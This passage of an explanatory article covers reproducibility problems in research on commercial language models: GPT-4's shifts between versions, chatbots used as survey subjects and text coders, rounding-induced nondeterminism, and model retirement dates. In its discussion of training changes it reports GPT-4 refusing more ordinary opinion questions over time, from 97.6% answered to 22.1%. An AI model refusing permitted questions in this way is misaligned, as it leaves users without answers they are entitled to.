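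A second task in the revised paper avoids the problem of a fixed yes or no answer. Chen and colleagues asked how many "happy numbers" a short range contained. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.) With the instruction to think step by step, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without that instruction, accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%. The decline appeared only when the researchers asked for reasoning that the June version no longer wrote out. Showing that this version could still reason would have required a prompt that made it do so.

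The coding test had a similar flaw. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the first version of the paper never checked whether the code was correct. In the revision, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and found that 70% of the June version's programs passed the tests, up from 52% for the earlier version.

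The formatting marks could still break a company's software, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of ability. But an investigator looking for the cause in training would need to know whether the model had lost an ability or only changed its behaviour.

### Why outsiders could not identify the training change

Narayanan and Kapoor guessed that one version might have seen more questions about primes during fine-tuning and the other more about composites. Chen and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had become generally worse at following instructions, which describes the change more broadly but doesn't explain what in training caused it.

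Several changes could have shortened GPT-4's answers. Raters or a reward model might have favoured short answers, or OpenAI might have added short examples to the supervised data. Safety training is another possible cause, because GPT-4 became more cautious over the same months. It answered 97.6% of 1,506 opinion-poll questions in March but only 22.1% in June, sometimes explaining that an AI has no personal opinions. Its replies to 100 sensitive questions, most of them refusals, shrank from an average of 652 characters to 141. Training on many brief refusals could plausibly have shortened its answers about prime numbers too.

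Any of these changes could have produced the same two finished models. Outsiders had no checkpoints from between March and June, no preference data and no list of what OpenAI had changed. The programmer Simon Willison said the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here" (Willison, 2023). OpenAI could have tested its intermediate checkpoints on the prime questions to find out when the answers changed, then retrained without the data added at that point.

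Outsiders can no longer repeat even the original comparison. OpenAI set the March version's shutdown for March 26, 2026, and its *Deprecation notice* listed October 23, 2026 for the June version.

### Chatbots as experimental subjects and as coders of text

Social scientists use chatbots in place of people in surveys and experiments, and to sort texts into categories. Either use can produce a published finding that depends on one version of one model.

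In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) used a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. Both get what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. Asking for 20 is the safe choice, but asking for 19 makes sense against an opponent who is likely to ask for 20. The researchers ran the game in 1,000 separate sessions with each of eight models. In October 2024 they repeated it on the commercial models and compared the results with those from April.

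GPT-4's request was 19 every time in both April and October. Claude 3 Sonnet's average request fell from 19.99 to 19.03. If all its requests were 19 or 20, as the very small spread suggests, the share that were 20 fell from about 99% to about 3%. A psychologist could have concluded in April that Claude ignores its opponent and in October that it thinks one step ahead. GPT-4's consistency depended on the prompt. When the rules included worked examples, its average request rose from 12.52 in April to 13.46 in October.

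In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT answer survey questions in the role of different people. Its average answers were close to those in a large US election survey, but the same prompt produced significantly different results over three months.

In their working paper *Replication for Language Models*, Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeatedly gave models and crowd workers the same labelling tasks over several months, a design described by Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*. The commercial models' labels varied more from run to run than the workers' did, and the variation affected later estimates and their statistical significance. Labels from a copy of Llama on the team's own computers varied less than the workers' did.

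Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the team compared several models with a single pool of workers, and that new research assistants each month might have varied just as much. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with people, but it doesn't affect the contrast between the hosted models and the local one, which matters more for rerunning studies.

Their own tests of Gemma 4, an open Google model, gave very stable results. Three runs on political advertisements had F1 scores (a measure of labelling accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144, though stable scores this low also show that a model can be consistently wrong. They suggest counting a replication as successful if its score falls within a margin set in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original average, which for these runs would mean between about 0.511 and 0.515. They also recommend checking the final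 estimates, because a model can get the same score while mislabelling different texts, and a few influential texts can change a regression.

Replacing an unavailable model with another can change a study's conclusion. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* compared three leading models' ratings of how exposed the same jobs were to AI, using the same criteria. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models. In a later county-level analysis, one model's labels gave a significant negative effect and another's gave an insignificant positive one. If only one of those models were still available, a careful replication could contradict the original study even if neither team had made a mistake.

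### Why the same prompt gives a different answer

New post-training is the most obvious cause of changing answers, but it can be easy to miss because a model name without a date may refer to whatever version the company currently offers. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that OpenAI updates the models behind names ending in "latest" without notice.

GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its opinion-poll answers between March and June 2023. Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice, which shows how much its answers vary by chance. Between runs, only 2.8% of the March version's answers differed, and 7.0% of the June version's. Most of the 27% must therefore reflect a difference between the versions. Not all changes are this large. *ChatLog* (2023) put questions from 21 benchmarks to ChatGPT daily and monthly, and Chen and colleagues report that most of the performance shifts it found were below 5%.

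A company can also change a chatbot's answers without further training by editing the system prompt. During the GPT-4o episode, anyone who tested ChatGPT on the Saturday and again on the Wednesday would have measured the combined effect of a changed system prompt and a different model. Researchers who use the API can write their own system prompt, which removes one source of change.

A model's answers can vary even when every setting is fixed. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable token, but the probabilities it calculates can differ slightly between runs. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A company's servers process many users'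 requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

*Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) measured this kind of variation by having Google's Gemini Flash repeatedly rate emotion in videos on a scale from 1 to 9, at a temperature of zero. The average standard deviation of the repeated ratings was less than 0.2 points. For open models on local hardware, the study fixed the computing environment and the batches, which should make the results identical.

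Rounding can't plausibly explain Claude 3 Sonnet's change in the money game, because its answers were nearly unanimous both times. Gao and colleagues list a dated version of the model, so new post-training shouldn't be responsible either. Something may have changed in how Anthropic served the model or in the researchers' own code, but it is impossible to tell from the answers alone.

### Retirement dates in late 2026

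If the developer has shut a model down, researchers can't rerun a study's prompts and compare the answers. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for named models and found 8,931 uses in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of these uses, the model's retirement date fell within two years of the paper's publication. In 256 cases, the model was retired before the paper came out, including 57 of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

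These figures are approximate because many abstracts give a name such as "GPT-4" without the version. Wolfrath and colleagues assigned that name a retirement date of October 23, 2026, but the March 2023 version was due to shut down seven months earlier. The total is also likely to rise. They listed GPT-4o, with about 1,300 papers, as having no retirement date, but an October 2026 thread on the OpenAI Developer Community forum mentions a shutdown on January 14, 2027. They used a version of GPT-4o to extract the model names, so their own study may soon be hard to rerun.

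OpenAI's current documentation divides models into active, deprecated and shut down. A deprecated model still works but has a retirement date, and OpenAI notifies affected customers by email. OpenAI can change that date, as it did for the GPT-4 version in the money game, which was first listed for March 26, 2026, and later for October 23. Access can also end in one product before another. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o left ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 but stayed in the API. From that day, researchers could repeat GPT-4o studies done through the API but not those done on the ChatGPT website.

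Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, according to an October 2025 copy of its *Model deprecations*. On November 23, 2026, the company announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, exactly 60 days later. A researcher who had just submitted a paper on Opus 4.5 might well lose access to it before the reviewers asked for another experiment.

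Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose models for comparative studies when it retires them, and hopes to make past models public again at some point. It has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping models available. The company made an exception for Opus 3, a popular model, but The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* notes that it has made no similar commitment for future models.

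### What each remedy restores

The remedies that researchers and companies propose mostly help people rerun a study. Few make it possible to retrain a model or explain its behaviour.

| Remedy | Rerunning | Retraining | Training explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated versions | Until shutdown, if the company serves them unchanged | No | Can show which version changed, but not why |
| Archived prompts and answers | No, but others can reanalyse them | No | Very little |
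| Open weights | Yes, with the same settings and similar hardware | Only with the data and code too | Only with training records too |
| Researcher access to a closed model | Yes, while access lasts | Only if the developer provides the means | Possible if it covers data, rewards and checkpoints |
| Preserved weights of retired models | Only if the developer reopens access | No | Only with training records too |

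The March 2023 version of GPT-4 remained available for about three years, long enough for anyone to investigate the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor had complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept its dated versions for only a few months. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera advise researchers to report the exact version along with the prompt, settings and date of access. This takes almost no effort, and without the exact version a later team may not know which model to request.

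Chen and colleagues published their prompts and GPT-4's answers, so anyone can still recalculate the scores in the table of primes and composites. But the most informative part of the reply came from 500 new questions, and an archive contains only answers to questions that were already asked. Archives can still become valuable after a model is shut down. In autumn 2026, a user of the OpenAI Developer Community forum was looking for saved answers from the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

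Open-weight models suit studies that use a model to label text, because a political scientist classifying speeches can choose any model that does it accurately. Someone studying why ChatGPT flatters people has less choice, because switching to Llama would make the study repeatable but change its subject to Llama. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) cautions that settings, prompt wording and the computing environment can alter the output of open models too.

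Researchers can also retest a finding on each new model, as the forum post *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* proposes. Its writer had helped replicate several safety papers and found incomplete code and settings that differed from the published ones. Once the code works, testing a new model can take a single command. Retesting would show whether a problem persists, which is often what a safety researcher most needs to know. But if the new model behaves differently, the original finding may have been wrong or the developer may have fixed the problem.

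Outside researchers could learn more from private access to a retired model than from any public archive, depending on what the access includes. Querying the model would let them rerun old tests and try new prompts. If they could also see the preference data, reward scores and intermediate checkpoints, they could look for the cause of a behaviour.

With Opus 4.5's weights, Anthropic could repeat any test on the model in ten years, but it would also need the data, reward models and training code from each stage of training to explain why the model has a particular habit. Anthropic plans to interview models before retiring them and to keep the results, although a model's account of itself is poor evidence about its training.
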